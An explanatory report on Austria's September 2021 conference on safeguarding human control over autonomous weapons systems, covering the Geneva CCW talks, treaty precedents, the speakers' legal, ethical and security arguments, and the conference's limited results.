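# Austria's September 2021 conference on human control over autonomous weapons

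## Why Austria called a conference on autonomous weapons

On 15 and 16 September 2021, Austria's Ministry for European and International Affairs held an online conference, "Safeguarding Human Control over Autonomous Weapons Systems", for two and a half hours each afternoon. The ministry's *Programme* (2021) lists a high-level opening panel, then expert panels on law, ethics and international security. Registration was open to states, international organisations, campaign groups, academics, companies and the press, according to *Safeguarding Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), a notice from Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. Austria's foreign minister had described the event as a first step towards a treaty.

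### The weapons and the idea of human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some weapons already in service come close. Phillips (2025), in *Ethical discourses on autonomous weapon systems*, gives the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can operate with or without an operator approving each shot. During the Iraq war, on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming enemy missile. The operators knew of no friendly aircraft nearby, and outdated equipment kept them from cross-checking with other radars. The order to engage followed, and a Patriot missile killed the Tornado's crew. Ten days later, another Patriot launched interceptors at a ballistic missile that did not exist. The interceptors found no target, switched on their own seekers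 and locked on to a US Navy Hornet jet, killing its pilot.

People were involved in the Tornado decision, but they lacked the information to judge it. Campaigners and many governments therefore ask for "meaningful" human control, which roughly means that a person understands the weapon well enough, and its use is limited enough, for that person to judge and answer for each attack. In *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, Moyes (2021) breaks this down into practical tests. The user must be able to understand how the system functions, rely on it, and limit where and for how long it operates. Unless the weapon passes these tests, a commander cannot predict what it will do in a particular place, and so cannot apply the law to a particular attack. Moyes runs Article 36, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the tests are also useful to people who don't want one.

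States have not agreed on a definition of meaningful human control. In 2021 most of those negotiating in Geneva wanted to use the term human "control", but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that objected, according to *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. By March 2026, ThePrint reported, the draft under discussion used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control". According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Turkey stated for the record that neither "judgment" nor "control" creates a new legal standard.

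The weapons themselves are also hard to define. Britain has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to acquire any. But, as Phillips points out, it uses that term only for machines with a human level of situational understanding, so its assurance does not cover some weapons that other governments would call autonomous.

### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

Governments have argued about this mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. They took up autonomous weapons there in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts has done the work since 2017. Every party to the CCW is a member of the group, and other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may attend, according to *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament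 office.

The group can make recommendations but not law. Its original task was to agree on possible recommendations about "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and in 2019 the parties added the task of clarifying, and possibly developing, the rules that apply. By then it had agreed on eleven guiding principles, among them that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. That law includes the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive civilian harm, but the principles did not specify what a state must do to meet those duties with an autonomous weapon. The group has not agreed on a final definition either. CCW GGE LAWS (2025), its draft text of December 2025, still offers only a working characterisation of such systems as weapons and technological components that together can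 identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a system still fits this description if a human has set the parameters of the target.

The CCW works by consensus, which a UN legal opinion cited in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". In practice, a single state can block a proposal that every other state supports. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the expert group start negotiating a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it) to keep humans in control of a weapon's critical functions. Austria's foreign ministry (BMEIA) told the cabinet in its *Vortrag an den Ministerrat* (2021) that the consensus rule had so far kept the group from getting this mandate.

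By 2021 many delegations supported a two-tier approach to new rules, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Proposals differed on which weapons to ban. Human Rights Watch proposed banning systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and all systems that target people, and regulating all others. France and Germany proposed banning only "fully" autonomous weapons, as distinct from "partially" autonomous ones. A government that supports two tiers therefore commits to little until it says which weapons belong in each and whether the rules would be binding.

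### Schallenberg's plan for a conference

Austria called for a ban in April 2018 and was, according to Phillips, the first Western democracy to do so. In November 2020 Foreign Minister Alexander Schallenberg told the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that Austria was planning a conference in Vienna in 2021 to start a process that would "hopefully lead to an international convention" on artificial intelligence on the battlefield. He wanted a movement of states, experts and non-governmental organisations, and thought that diplomats had so far neglected the subject. Connor (2020) reported the interview for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle in *Austria wants ethical rules for killer robots*.

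Members of the National Council (Nationalrat), the lower house of the Austrian parliament, introduced a resolution on the same subject five days after that report. The council's human rights committee gave their reasons in its report, *Bericht des Ausschusses für Menschenrechte*. The sponsors argued that only a human can weigh whether the civilian harm from an attack would be disproportionate, and that no algorithm can recognise a soldier who is no longer able to fight. They also feared an arms race, a lower threshold for going to war and a loss of legal responsibility. Their claim about what algorithms can recognise is a rather absolute prediction about technology, but their point about responsibility would stand even if that prediction proved wrong.

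The Nationalrat adopted the resolution unanimously on 24 February 2021. Ernst-Dziedzic (2021), the resolution's Green sponsor, told the chamber that a short speech would do because there was so much agreement. In the resolution, *Verbot von autonomen Waffensystemen ohne menschliche Kontrolle („Killer-Robotern“)* (2021), the Nationalrat asked the government to work for a ban under international law on autonomous weapons without comprehensive human control, both in the CCW and in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. It also asked the government to help keep such weapons out of the European Defence Fund.

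Schallenberg spoke in the same late-night sitting. One deputy, Robert Laimer, had asked for a national law against producing such weapons or moving them through Austria. Schallenberg (2021) replied that the government wanted to go much further and seek a worldwide ban, and he announced an international conference in Vienna for the autumn. The conference was meant to start a process like those that had led to the bans on cluster munitions, landmines and nuclear weapons. He expected a treaty "in einigen Jahren" (in a few years).

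### The three precedents

Those comparisons implied a way to proceed, because in all three cases supporters of a ban had given up on a forum that required consensus. This history comes from Human Rights Watch, which advocates doing the same for autonomous weapons.

In the mid-1990s the first Review Conference of the CCW, a meeting its parties hold about every five years to take stock, produced a complicated protocol on landmines but no ban. In October 1996, 75 states that wanted a ban met in Ottawa, where the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return and sign a treaty by the end of 1997, which they did. Only states that had endorsed the goal could take full part in the final negotiations, and a two-thirds majority could decide matters of substance, so no opponent could hold up the text from inside the talks. The negotiators never needed to use the voting rule.

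Norway followed the same pattern for cluster munitions. It announced a separate process on the last day of the CCW's 2006 Review Conference, after several states had blocked negotiations there. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin.

The nuclear ban went through the UN General Assembly instead, where states vote. After the 2015 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus, 123 states voted in 2016 to open negotiations on a ban. States adopted the treaty in 2017 with one abstention and one vote against, which would have been enough to block it under a consensus rule.

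Austria belonged to the core group of states in each of these efforts, and each included a conference in Vienna, held in February 1997, December 2007 and 2014 respectively. The Austrian foreign minister's promise of a Vienna conference on autonomous weapons therefore followed precedent. But the September 2021 programme offered panels and questions from the audience, without a treaty deadline or a pledge. By the time of the 1997 and 2007 conferences, groups of states had already set themselves the goal of a treaty and a date for finishing it, and the 2014 conference led to a pledge that 127 states signed.

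In these precedents, leaving a consensus forum also meant going ahead without major military powers. China, Russia and the United States stayed out of both the landmine and the cluster munition treaties, and the nuclear-armed states refused to negotiate on the nuclear ban. Human Rights Watch argues that the treaties changed behaviour anyway, citing the destruction of more than 55 million antipersonnel mines and the stigma now attached to these weapons. This is good evidence for landmines but weaker evidence for autonomous weapons. Treaty members could clear and destroy mines that armies had already scattered across many countries, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to restrain a technology that the states most likely to stay out were still developing.

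### The Geneva talks in the summer of 2021

Meanwhile the pandemic had disrupted the official talks. The expert group produced no report in 2020. In April 2021 Alexander Kmentt, head of the Austrian ministry's disarmament department, told a national commission on humanitarian law that work in the CCW was extremely difficult. The group had not met that year, and Kmentt thought it doubtful whether and how an effort to write new rules would move forward. The minutes, BMEIA's *Virtuelle Sitzung der Nationalen Kommission zur Umsetzung des Humanitären Völkerrechts* (2021), record that Austria still planned to hold its conference in Vienna in the autumn if the pandemic allowed.

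The experts finally met in Geneva from 3 to 13 August. Moyes came away encouraged, because most delegations were now arguing within the same two-tier outline instead of talking past each other. They still wanted different things from it:

- Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico, New Zealand and many others wanted new law, with both prohibitions and positive obligations. Bruun's list of supporters for the year also includes the African Union's 55 members and China.
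- France, Germany and a few others accepted the outline but not, for the time being, a treaty. They hoped for a political outcome, possibly as early as the Review Conference that December.
- Britain, India, Russia and the United States rejected new law and also resisted the two-tier outline.

The members of the last group differed among themselves. Bruun records that, over the whole year, the United States pushed for a non-binding code of conduct, while Russia held that existing law was sufficient and would accept at most something like a manual.

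Halfway through the session the group's chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, circulated draft recommendations that borrowed from the French and German idea. They rejected "fully autonomous" weapons, defined as systems designed to operate outside any framework of human command and control. Moyes, a campaigner, objected that no army would build such a thing. If switching a weapon on counts as placing it under command, the ban would cover no weapon that anyone would use. Several delegations also doubted that states could base rules on levels of autonomy. A political declaration using that definition might have passed by consensus without constraining anyone.

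### The treaty ambition and the stated aim

The conference took place a month later, and its official website gave a more modest goal than Schallenberg had. The Austrian Ministry for European and International Affairs' *Safeguarding Human Control over Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes the goal as "contributing to a successful and substantive outcome" of the expert group and helping states reach common understandings. It mentions neither a treaty nor a new process. The timing fit this narrower goal, since the experts' next session opened on 24 September, eight days after the conference closed, and they had to make recommendations to the Review Conference in December.

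Austria had not given up on a treaty. Schallenberg told the conference that it would ideally be a first step towards one, as Acheson and Pytlak reported in *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* (2021). In late November, the ministry (BMEIA) told the cabinet in a paper prepared for the Review Conference that Austria would press there for negotiations on an instrument under international law. Seeking a treaty was compatible, at least on paper, with seeking a substantive outcome in Geneva, which for a government with Austria's views could well have meant a mandate to negotiate one.

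It is harder to tell whether the ministry still planned in September to build a separate process, on the landmine model. Schallenberg's February speech suggests that it did, while the cabinet paper suggests a return to the Geneva talks. The parliamentary resolution also allowed for work in the General Assembly. The ministry may have softened its wording to attract governments that opposed a treaty, but it gave no reason on the website. The plan may also not have changed. Canada and Norway started their separate processes only after a CCW Review Conference had not produced what they wanted, and in September 2021 the next one was still three months away.

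## The opening panel and the host's conclusions

The conference began on Wednesday 15 September with four speakers and two video messages. A panel on law followed that afternoon, and the panels on ethics and international security met on Thursday. Sixteen speakers shared five hours, so each had less than twenty minutes, including questions. The journalist Hannelore Veit moderated the opening panel and asked the questions herself, while the three expert panels took questions from the audience.

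It is unclear how many people or governments took part. The programme from the Austrian Ministry for European and International Affairs and the longest account of the event, by Acheson and Pytlak, contain no attendance figure, and the ministry does not seem to have published one later.

### What the opening speakers argued

Schallenberg presented artificial intelligence as the next task for a country that had been in the "vanguard" of disarmament. He argued that technology was moving faster than the rules for it, and that ethics, morality and law all forbid leaving decisions over life and death to an algorithm. He had told the Austrian parliament much the same in February, but in September he also talked about companies. He warned against technophobia and wanted the technology industry to join the discussions, because policymakers needed its help to understand the subject. But he said that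 governments could not leave human control to self-regulation by industry. He distinguished today's technology companies from traditional arms makers and dealers, so he probably had the technology companies in mind as partners.

Besides weapons, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, was worried about digital attacks that stay below the threshold of an armed attack, systems that behave unpredictably during a crisis, and the difficulty of establishing who is responsible for an attack. Armed groups and other non-state actors can also get these technologies more easily than older weapons, so she found it unhelpful to think of an AI arms race in Cold War terms. Few states have nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are developing the basic technologies of autonomous weapons and many others can obtain them. If she is right, a deal among a few military powers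 would not contain the problem. She told the panel that any approach would work only if a broad majority of states supported it and carried it out.

Nakamitsu saw two ways forward within the UN. States could exchange information about how they apply international humanitarian law, or they could agree to limits on certain capabilities. Cooperation on reviewing new weapons could support both. Exchanging information requires no new law, so even a government that opposed a treaty could accept it. She also referred to calls by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, for a ban, although in the recent report she cited, on a "common agenda", he called for limitations. The difference between a ban and limitations matters in a two-tier debate. In December, Guterres asked the Review Conference for "restrictions on the use of certain types of autonomous weapons", according to Lincoln Daily News'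 *U.N. chief urges action on 'killer robots' as Geneva talks open*.

Gilles Carbonnier, vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gave the most definite answer on what to prohibit and what to regulate. He said that existing law applies to every new weapon, but that states need to clarify how. He also said that autonomous weapons pose distinct problems that require binding rules. In May, the ICRC had recommended that states ban some of these weapons, including all that target people, and limit the others. Carbonnier called the targeting of people by such systems "death by algorithm". He added that fighting wars in cities made violations more likely. He saw an opportunity to "draw a clear normative line".

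Phil Twyford, New Zealand's disarmament minister and a former Oxfam campaigner, saw autonomous weapons as one of the great moral issues of the time. He also talked more than the others about power. He said the large military states were already developing these weapons and did not want to give up the advantages they expected. He feared a "new political economy" in which the technology became tied to those states' economic and military interests, making them harder to persuade. This is an argument for acting early, but it is in slight tension with Nakamitsu's. Twyford expected powerful states to resist, which could be a reason to start without them, while Nakamitsu wanted as many states as possible to take part. Acheson and Pytlak do not record the two discussing this.

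Twyford said that his government was consulting its armed forces and technology sector, and weighing economic interests, before settling its policy. Two months later, a cabinet committee that included him approved a policy. The minute, New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), is cooler in tone than his remarks to the conference. The committee agreed to seek a legally binding instrument, but also to support non-binding guidelines or declarations in the meantime. It regarded some existing autonomous weapons as acceptable and noted that others might bring military benefits, which New Zealand's close military partners were pursuing. It gave realising those benefits as one reason for having rules.

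The panel ended with the video messages. Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, reported that its member states had agreed on a draft recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence. The draft dealt mainly with civilian uses, but she drew a general point from it, that AI cannot take over human responsibility. Belgium's message also supported human control, described growing agreement on banning some systems and regulating others, and took a clear position on where states should do this.

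### The dispute over the forum

Belgium said the CCW was the right forum because everyone with a stake in the matter took part in it. Belgium was chairing the CCW's expert group at the time, so it had an interest in the group's success, but its argument is serious. The CCW's members include China, Israel and the United States, and a rule those governments accept would bind some of the states most able to build autonomous weapons.

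Nakamitsu also favoured Geneva, urging states to redouble their efforts in the CCW. She called the December Review Conference an "inflection point" and supported a paper by the expert group's chair as a basis for agreement. This was probably the August draft, which Moyes had criticised for proposing a ban on weapons no army would build.

The two ministers were less committed to the CCW. Twyford said he would like to give it every possible opportunity, which implies that those opportunities could run out. Both he and Schallenberg spoke warmly of working with campaigners on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and Twyford called the landmine treaty an "extraordinary act of moral leadership". Since both treaties were negotiated outside the CCW, a listener could easily have taken this as a hint that a treaty on autonomous weapons could be too, but in Acheson and Pytlak's account neither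 minister proposed moving the talks.

The next day, Wanda Muñoz, a campaigner from a Latin American disarmament network, explicitly proposed that like-minded countries start a process elsewhere if the CCW did not agree to negotiate a treaty. In her view, more discussion without action would benefit only those who wanted to produce the weapons.

Moyes, who spoke on the legal panel, made a case for a treaty that did not depend on leaving the CCW. In his published remarks, *International law and safeguarding human control* (Moyes, 2021), he pointed out that the CCW's preamble affirms the need to keep developing the law of armed conflict, and that its protocols do more than repeat general rules. A government that asks for a new protocol is therefore using the convention as its founders intended. But when an audience member asked how to define human control, Moyes replied that it was more important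 to bring together a group of states willing to lead and to draft a legal instrument. Such a group could work inside the CCW, but it would still face the consensus rule.

Thomas Hajnoczi, a former head of the Austrian ministry's disarmament department, criticised that rule at a webinar in October. *AI on the Battlefield* (2021), published by the VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, reports him as saying that the rule allows only for the lowest common denominator. Nakamitsu's test of a broad majority does not settle the choice of forum, because a treaty from outside the CCW could meet that test without the main military powers, as the landmine ban did.

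New Zealand put off choosing between the CCW and another forum. Its cabinet committee decided in November to seek an ambitious new mandate for the expert group and to build a coalition that could work in the CCW and in "any other credible fora that emerge".

### Who was missing

The programme included no government speaker from a state opposed to a treaty. Schallenberg and Twyford were the only ministers, and Colonel Markus Reisner, of the Austrian military academy, was the only serving officer. Two speakers worked for UN bodies and two for the ICRC. The other nine were researchers, campaigners and one company executive. Counting Belgium's message, three governments presented their views. Britain, India, Russia and the United States, which had all rejected new law in Geneva in August, were not among them. Austria may have invited them and received refusals, but there is no public evidence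 either way. Registration was open, so their diplomats could have registered and asked questions, but Acheson and Pytlak do not identify the people who did.

As a result, nobody on the panels had the task of arguing against a treaty. One argument against it is that autonomy may make weapons more useful, or even better. At the expert group's next session, which began the following week, India, Japan and Australia argued that such weapons have significant benefits, according to SafeGround's *Australia’s Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy*, which criticizes that view. In the opening panel, Schallenberg and Nakamitsu praised the benefits of technology in general, which is much easier to agree with.

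Campaigners, however, were well represented. The biographies on the conference website, *Speakers*, link three of the twelve expert panellists to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty. They were Moyes, Muñoz and Liz O'Sullivan, an adviser to the campaign. A fourth, Emilia Javorsky, led advocacy on autonomous weapons at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Each of the three expert panels had at least one advocate and no declared opponent.

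The panel had no arms manufacturer or large technology company either, although Schallenberg had asked for industry to be involved. O'Sullivan, the only company executive, ran Parity, a firm that helps businesses manage the risks of their AI models. She had left an earlier employer because it would not rule out building weapons. Two other panellists had some experience closer to the arms business, but neither represented a company that might have to follow the rules. Reisner had worked for a German drone maker for a year, and Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, sat on an expert commission on the responsible use of technology in a planned European air combat system.

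Article 36 introduced Moyes's remarks on its website by calling the conference another indication of "growing political will and policy coherence amongst states". The conference is poor evidence for that, because Austria had been calling for a ban since 2018, Twyford's government had also argued in August for new law, and those who disagreed were not on stage. Moyes was more careful in his remarks, conceding that "we might not yet all agree" on the shape of the rules. The August talks in Geneva are a better guide to what governments thought, because the opponents spoke there.

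### What Austria concluded

Austria does not appear to have published a chair's summary, a host's own account of a meeting, which participants do not negotiate or adopt. The programme ends with "Closing" and names no speaker for it, and Acheson and Pytlak describe nothing after the final panel's questions. Schallenberg did give a closing summary when he chaired a larger conference in Vienna in April 2024, according to Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*.

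The closest thing to a conclusion from 2021 is the hope Schallenberg expressed in his opening remarks for a first step towards a treaty. This was the host's aim for the meeting, and there is no sign that the participants endorsed it or that Austria asked them to.

Austrian officials also made little use of the conference that autumn. The United Nations (2021) summary of Schallenberg's speech to the General Assembly has one clause on autonomous weapons and does not mention the conference, though the summary is short and may leave things out. BMEIA's cabinet paper of 26 November is stronger evidence. It reviewed Austria's work on autonomous weapons, including the 2018 proposal and the parliamentary resolution, but omitted the conference, which the ministry itself had held ten weeks earlier.

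The surviving record also comes largely from one side. Acheson and Pytlak wrote their account for Reaching Critical Will, part of a peace organisation that supports a treaty, and published it the day after the conference. The account's headline includes "bold support for a ban", but Carbonnier, Belgium and several of the experts wanted to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In that account, Carbonnier applied "death by algorithm" to the targeting of people. The following week, Acheson (2021) went a little further in the editorial *Constraining militarism and controlling weapons*, attributing the phrase to Schallenberg as well and using it in a general argument for prohibiting autonomous weapons.

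Their reports of what each person said seem more reliable than their headline. They recorded points that do not help their cause, such as Belgium's defence of the CCW, and their summary of Moyes's talk matches the text he published. But they mostly paraphrased, and selected "highlights" from the opening discussion, so they may have left out a disagreement that seemed minor to them.

Kmentt, the ministry's disarmament chief, assessed the Geneva talks more frankly on 11 November, when he briefed the national commission on humanitarian law. According to the minutes, BMEIA's *Hybride Sitzung der Nationalen Kommission zur Umsetzung des Humanitären Völkerrechts* (2021), he complained that the talks were paying too little attention to substance and too much to whether the process should stay in the CCW, and he considered it extremely unlikely that the CCW would produce a ban. The minutes mention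 the September conference only as a past event. The ministry was already planning another one in Vienna for 2022 with like-minded states, involving the ICRC and relevant non-governmental organisations. Austria was going to ask the CCW in December for a treaty that Kmentt hardly expected to get there, while preparing to gather supporters in Vienna.

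## The legal, ethical and security arguments of the expert panels

The panel on law discussed what existing law fails to do, which a government would first want to know when deciding whether to support a treaty. The panels on ethics and international security added reasons to support one that don't depend on the answer. Acheson and Pytlak give the main record of all three panels.

### Whether existing law requires human control

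Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, conceded that no rule of international humanitarian law explicitly requires human control, but argued that several rules imply it. The duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive civilian harm, and the responsibility of commanders for their subordinates, make sense only if a person can make these judgements and answer for them. She concluded that the law already requires human control in general, and that states need a new framework to settle what it means in practice.

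She also relied on the Martens clause, which applies where no treaty specifically covers a situation. Under the version in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people in such situations remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Hoffberger-Pippan pointed out that the International Court of Justice had invoked the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, as a way to deal with fast-changing military technology. When an audience member asked about people who dismiss the clause as non-binding, she replied that it appears in binding treaties but might not place direct obligations on states.

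This is a considerable concession, because it means the clause can support her reading of other rules but probably can't ban a weapon by itself. The history of blinding lasers supports this conclusion. In the 1990s, many states thought these lasers violated the principles of humanity and public conscience, but states disagreed on whether existing law allowed the weapons, and they settled the matter with a new CCW protocol in 1995.

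Vincent Boulanin presented a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, set three conditions for lawful use:

- The user can reliably foresee whether the weapon's effects would break the law.
- The user can operate the weapon so that its effects stay within the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.
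- Investigators can trace what the weapon did back to the people responsible.

These conditions leave open how much people must do themselves. Boulanin and colleagues found no general answer in the law, and described two ways of reading it. Under the first, an army may use any mix of people and machines if the results are lawful. Under the second, the law also requires people to make certain judgements. Hoffberger-Pippan's argument depends on the second reading, so a government that prefers the first could accept all three of Boulanin's conditions and still reject her conclusion.

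Laurent Gisel, an ICRC lawyer, explained his organisation's proposals of May 2021. Besides the ban on targeting people that Carbonnier had defended on the opening panel, the ICRC wanted states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it recommended four kinds of limit:

- on targets, for example allowing only objects that are military by nature
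- on how long, how widely and at what scale a weapon operates
- on situations, for example allowing use only where no civilians are present
- on the relationship between operator and machine, so that a person can supervise it and switch it off in time.

Gisel told the audience that unpredictable weapons are already unlawful, because nobody can guarantee that their effects will stay within legal limits. A ban would therefore mostly restate existing law, but he thought a written rule would still make the law clearer, as it had for blinding lasers. That clarity depends on the wording, and Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, told Defense One (2021) that if states took up the proposals, the debate would move to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable".

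### A weapon left active for three days

To illustrate the limits on area and duration, suppose a commander launches a weapon that circles until its sensors detect something matching a stored target profile. The commander sets it to search 900 square kilometres for three days and to strike a type of truck that the enemy has requisitioned to carry troops. On Monday morning the trucks in the area are full of soldiers, and a strike would be lawful.

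An autonomous weapon whose target profile contains only the shape of a truck cannot detect changes in who is using a truck or whether civilians are nearby. For example, the enemy may return a requisitioned truck to the farmer who owns it. According to ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a requisitioned truck is a military objective only while the enemy is using it for military purposes, so a strike after its return would hit a civilian object. Families may also flee the fighting in trucks of the same shape, and a truck that still carries soldiers may be parked beside a market, where an attack would cause excessive civilian harm.

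The ICRC considers that the attack begins when the commander activates the weapon. The commander must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might make in the area during those three days would be lawful, allowing for foreseeable changes. No commander could honestly be satisfied of that on Monday. The commander might be if the weapon could strike only tanks and searched, for an hour, one stretch of road that scouts had just observed, because little can change in an hour and a tank is a military objective by nature.

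Moyes, whose tests for human control already included limits on area and duration, argued for such limits to the panel in general terms. He wanted them to be flexible, since some situations are easier to understand than others. He also wanted users to have a duty to understand what will trigger the weapon, though he thought fewer states agreed on this duty.

The argument is weaker if the attack does not begin at activation, and the ICRC acknowledges that views differ on whether it does. A commander who kept watching the area and could recall the weapon could revise the judgement as circumstances changed, so three days would be less troubling while the communications link held.

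Moyes proposed a ban on targeting people because he considered it dehumanising for machines to kill people automatically on the basis of sensor data. He did not claim that existing law directly requires the ban, but there are legal dangers too. An army might treat physical traits associated with age and gender as signs that someone is a fighter, and soldiers who are surrendering or wounded are protected even where there are no civilians. Restricting such weapons to areas without civilians would also put the burden on civilians to stay away. The ICRC relies more on the law, and finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations.

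### The argument that existing law is enough

The commander in the example would arguably be breaking the law already, which helps opponents of a treaty because a new rule against something unlawful may add little. Human Rights Watch reports that India, Russia and the United States told the expert group in autumn 2021 that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. Portugal, which did not rule out a treaty, suggested a non-binding compendium of applicable law, and several opponents of a treaty took up the idea. Austria replied that academics and campaigners had already done this work.

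Governments could agree on what the law requires and still disagree on whether to add to it. Their disagreement over whether the law is adequate therefore doesn't quite establish Human Rights Watch's claim that there is dangerous confusion about how it applies. The SIPRI work is better evidence. Boulanin and colleagues found disputes about the content of the law, including whether a machine may make the value judgements the law calls for. Two years later SIPRI (2023) still described the interpretation of the rules as partly "unclear or disputed". Two armies could therefore both sincerely claim to obey the law while one used a weapon that the other considered illegal. A treaty would help if it were worded precisely enough to settle such disputes.

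National weapons reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon could be used lawfully, are another possible safeguard. Gisel and Belgium both gave them a role, and a government can conduct them without any agreement with rivals. But a reviewer may be unable to understand an opaque system, and the ICRC points out that some machine-learning systems can change how they function after activation. A review also covers a weapon's normal or expected use, whereas the legality of an attack depends on the circumstances at the time. The weapon in the example could pass a review for use against warships at sea and still be unlawful to use over farmland.

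According to Acheson and Pytlak's account, nobody on the panel said how many hours or square kilometres would be too many. Flexible limits like those Moyes wanted would leave much of that decision to commanders, who already make it under existing law.

### Software, bias and the people affected

Colonel Markus Reisner opened the ethics panel by discussing weapons already in use. He argued that people now exercise control through computer networks, so autonomy involves software as much as robots. Software follows its instructions mechanically and has no ethics. He mentioned simulations in which an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot because it was more aggressive. In his view, only a technical failure or an outside command can stop such a machine, so designers must ensure that people can intervene at any time.

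This requirement conflicts with one of the main military reasons for autonomy. Frank Sauer, who spoke on the security panel, explained at a VCDNP webinar a month later that autonomous weapons can keep operating when the enemy disrupts communications. An operator who has lost contact cannot intervene. A designer could make the weapon shut down when it loses contact, but an enemy could then disable it by jamming the signal. Reisner does not seem to have addressed this. By contrast, the Patriot operators in 2003 could intervene but did not know they needed to.

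Wanda Muñoz, the campaigner who had proposed going outside the CCW if it failed to act, wanted governments to give priority to people who live with armed conflict. She considered them experts because of their experience of remote warfare, which she expected autonomous weapons to make much worse. She made five demands:

- a treaty that bans weapons without meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and regulates the rest
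- a central place for human rights
- consistency with the commitments on AI ethics that countries have already made
- rules for all autonomous weapons, and not only "lethal" ones
- measures to hold people accountable for the consequences of use.

The fourth demand concerns the name of the Geneva talks, which refers to "lethal" systems. Boulanin and colleagues also avoid the word, because lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon, and a weapon can do serious harm without killing.

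Liz O'Sullivan drew on her time at Clarifai, an AI start-up that at first avoided military contracts. The company later joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses image-recognition software to support military operations. She said the work brought surveillance and extreme security measures into the company. Some colleagues asked to move to other projects once they learned what they were working on, then realised that data from those projects could also reach the military. She organised opposition there before she left.

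O'Sullivan's technical argument was about bias. A model trained on examples that represent some groups badly tends to make more mistakes about those groups. She came to believe that developers could never remove this bias completely, and told the audience that the unpredictability of battle makes the problem worse. Her argument is strongest for weapons that identify people and much weaker for systems that shoot down missiles, though these may fail in other ways.

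### Whether machines might make fewer mistakes

The argument from bias also leaves out the comparison with soldiers, who have prejudices too. Benjamin Tallis made the case for machines at two internet governance meetings in 2025. He represented Helsing, a German company that makes drones and AI for battle networks, so he had a commercial interest. At the first meeting, in Strasbourg in May, he argued that commanders have always delegated limited tasks to subordinates they have trained and tested, and can trust machines on the same basis. He also pointed to the terrible inaccuracy of past strategic bombing, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Pre 10* (2025). At the second, in Norway in June, he added that combining many sensors can make weapons more precise, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He expected armies to use autonomous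 targeting mainly in places such as the front line in Ukraine, where civilians cannot move freely.

Anja Kaspersen, of the engineers' association IEEE, answered him in Strasbourg. She said that when circumstances change and an order no longer fits, a subordinate has to understand the commander's intent, or the purpose behind the order, which in her view current AI could not do. Claims about what AI cannot do soon become outdated, but her point about reliability seems more durable. A system can pass its tests and then behave differently in another setting, and armies increasingly buy ready-trained models that their users had little part in specifying. A commander can therefore learn less from testing than Tallis suggested, unless the tests closely resemble the battle.

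Tallis's opening remarks contained no figures comparing the mistakes of soldiers and machines in similar attacks, and his front-line example does not answer Moyes's concern about soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. But he identified a real difficulty for opponents of these weapons, who often argue from human dignity. Human Rights Watch quotes the scholar Peter Asaro, who holds that how a decision to kill is made matters as well as its outcome. On this view, even a very accurate machine should not choose whom to kill. If such machines spared more civilians, more civilians would die under a ban, and no panellist in 2021 is on record as saying whether that would be acceptable.

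Gerald Folkvord, of Amnesty International Norway, asked at the June meeting whom a court should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon kills someone unlawfully. Tallis had said that Helsing was investing in AI that can explain its actions. Such explanations would help investigators, but they would still have to decide whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer was at fault.

### What civilian rules can contribute

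Charlotte Stix, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, described the European Union's 2018 AI strategy. An expert group working on the strategy defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, with requirements including human oversight, safety and transparency. Stix warned against "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to make a questionable technology look acceptable. Irakli Khodeli of UNESCO said the organisation's draft principles require the use of AI to be justifiable and proportionate, and not to involve decisions over life and death. He hoped that worldwide standards for civilian AI would give people a shared understanding that would help them resist military uses.

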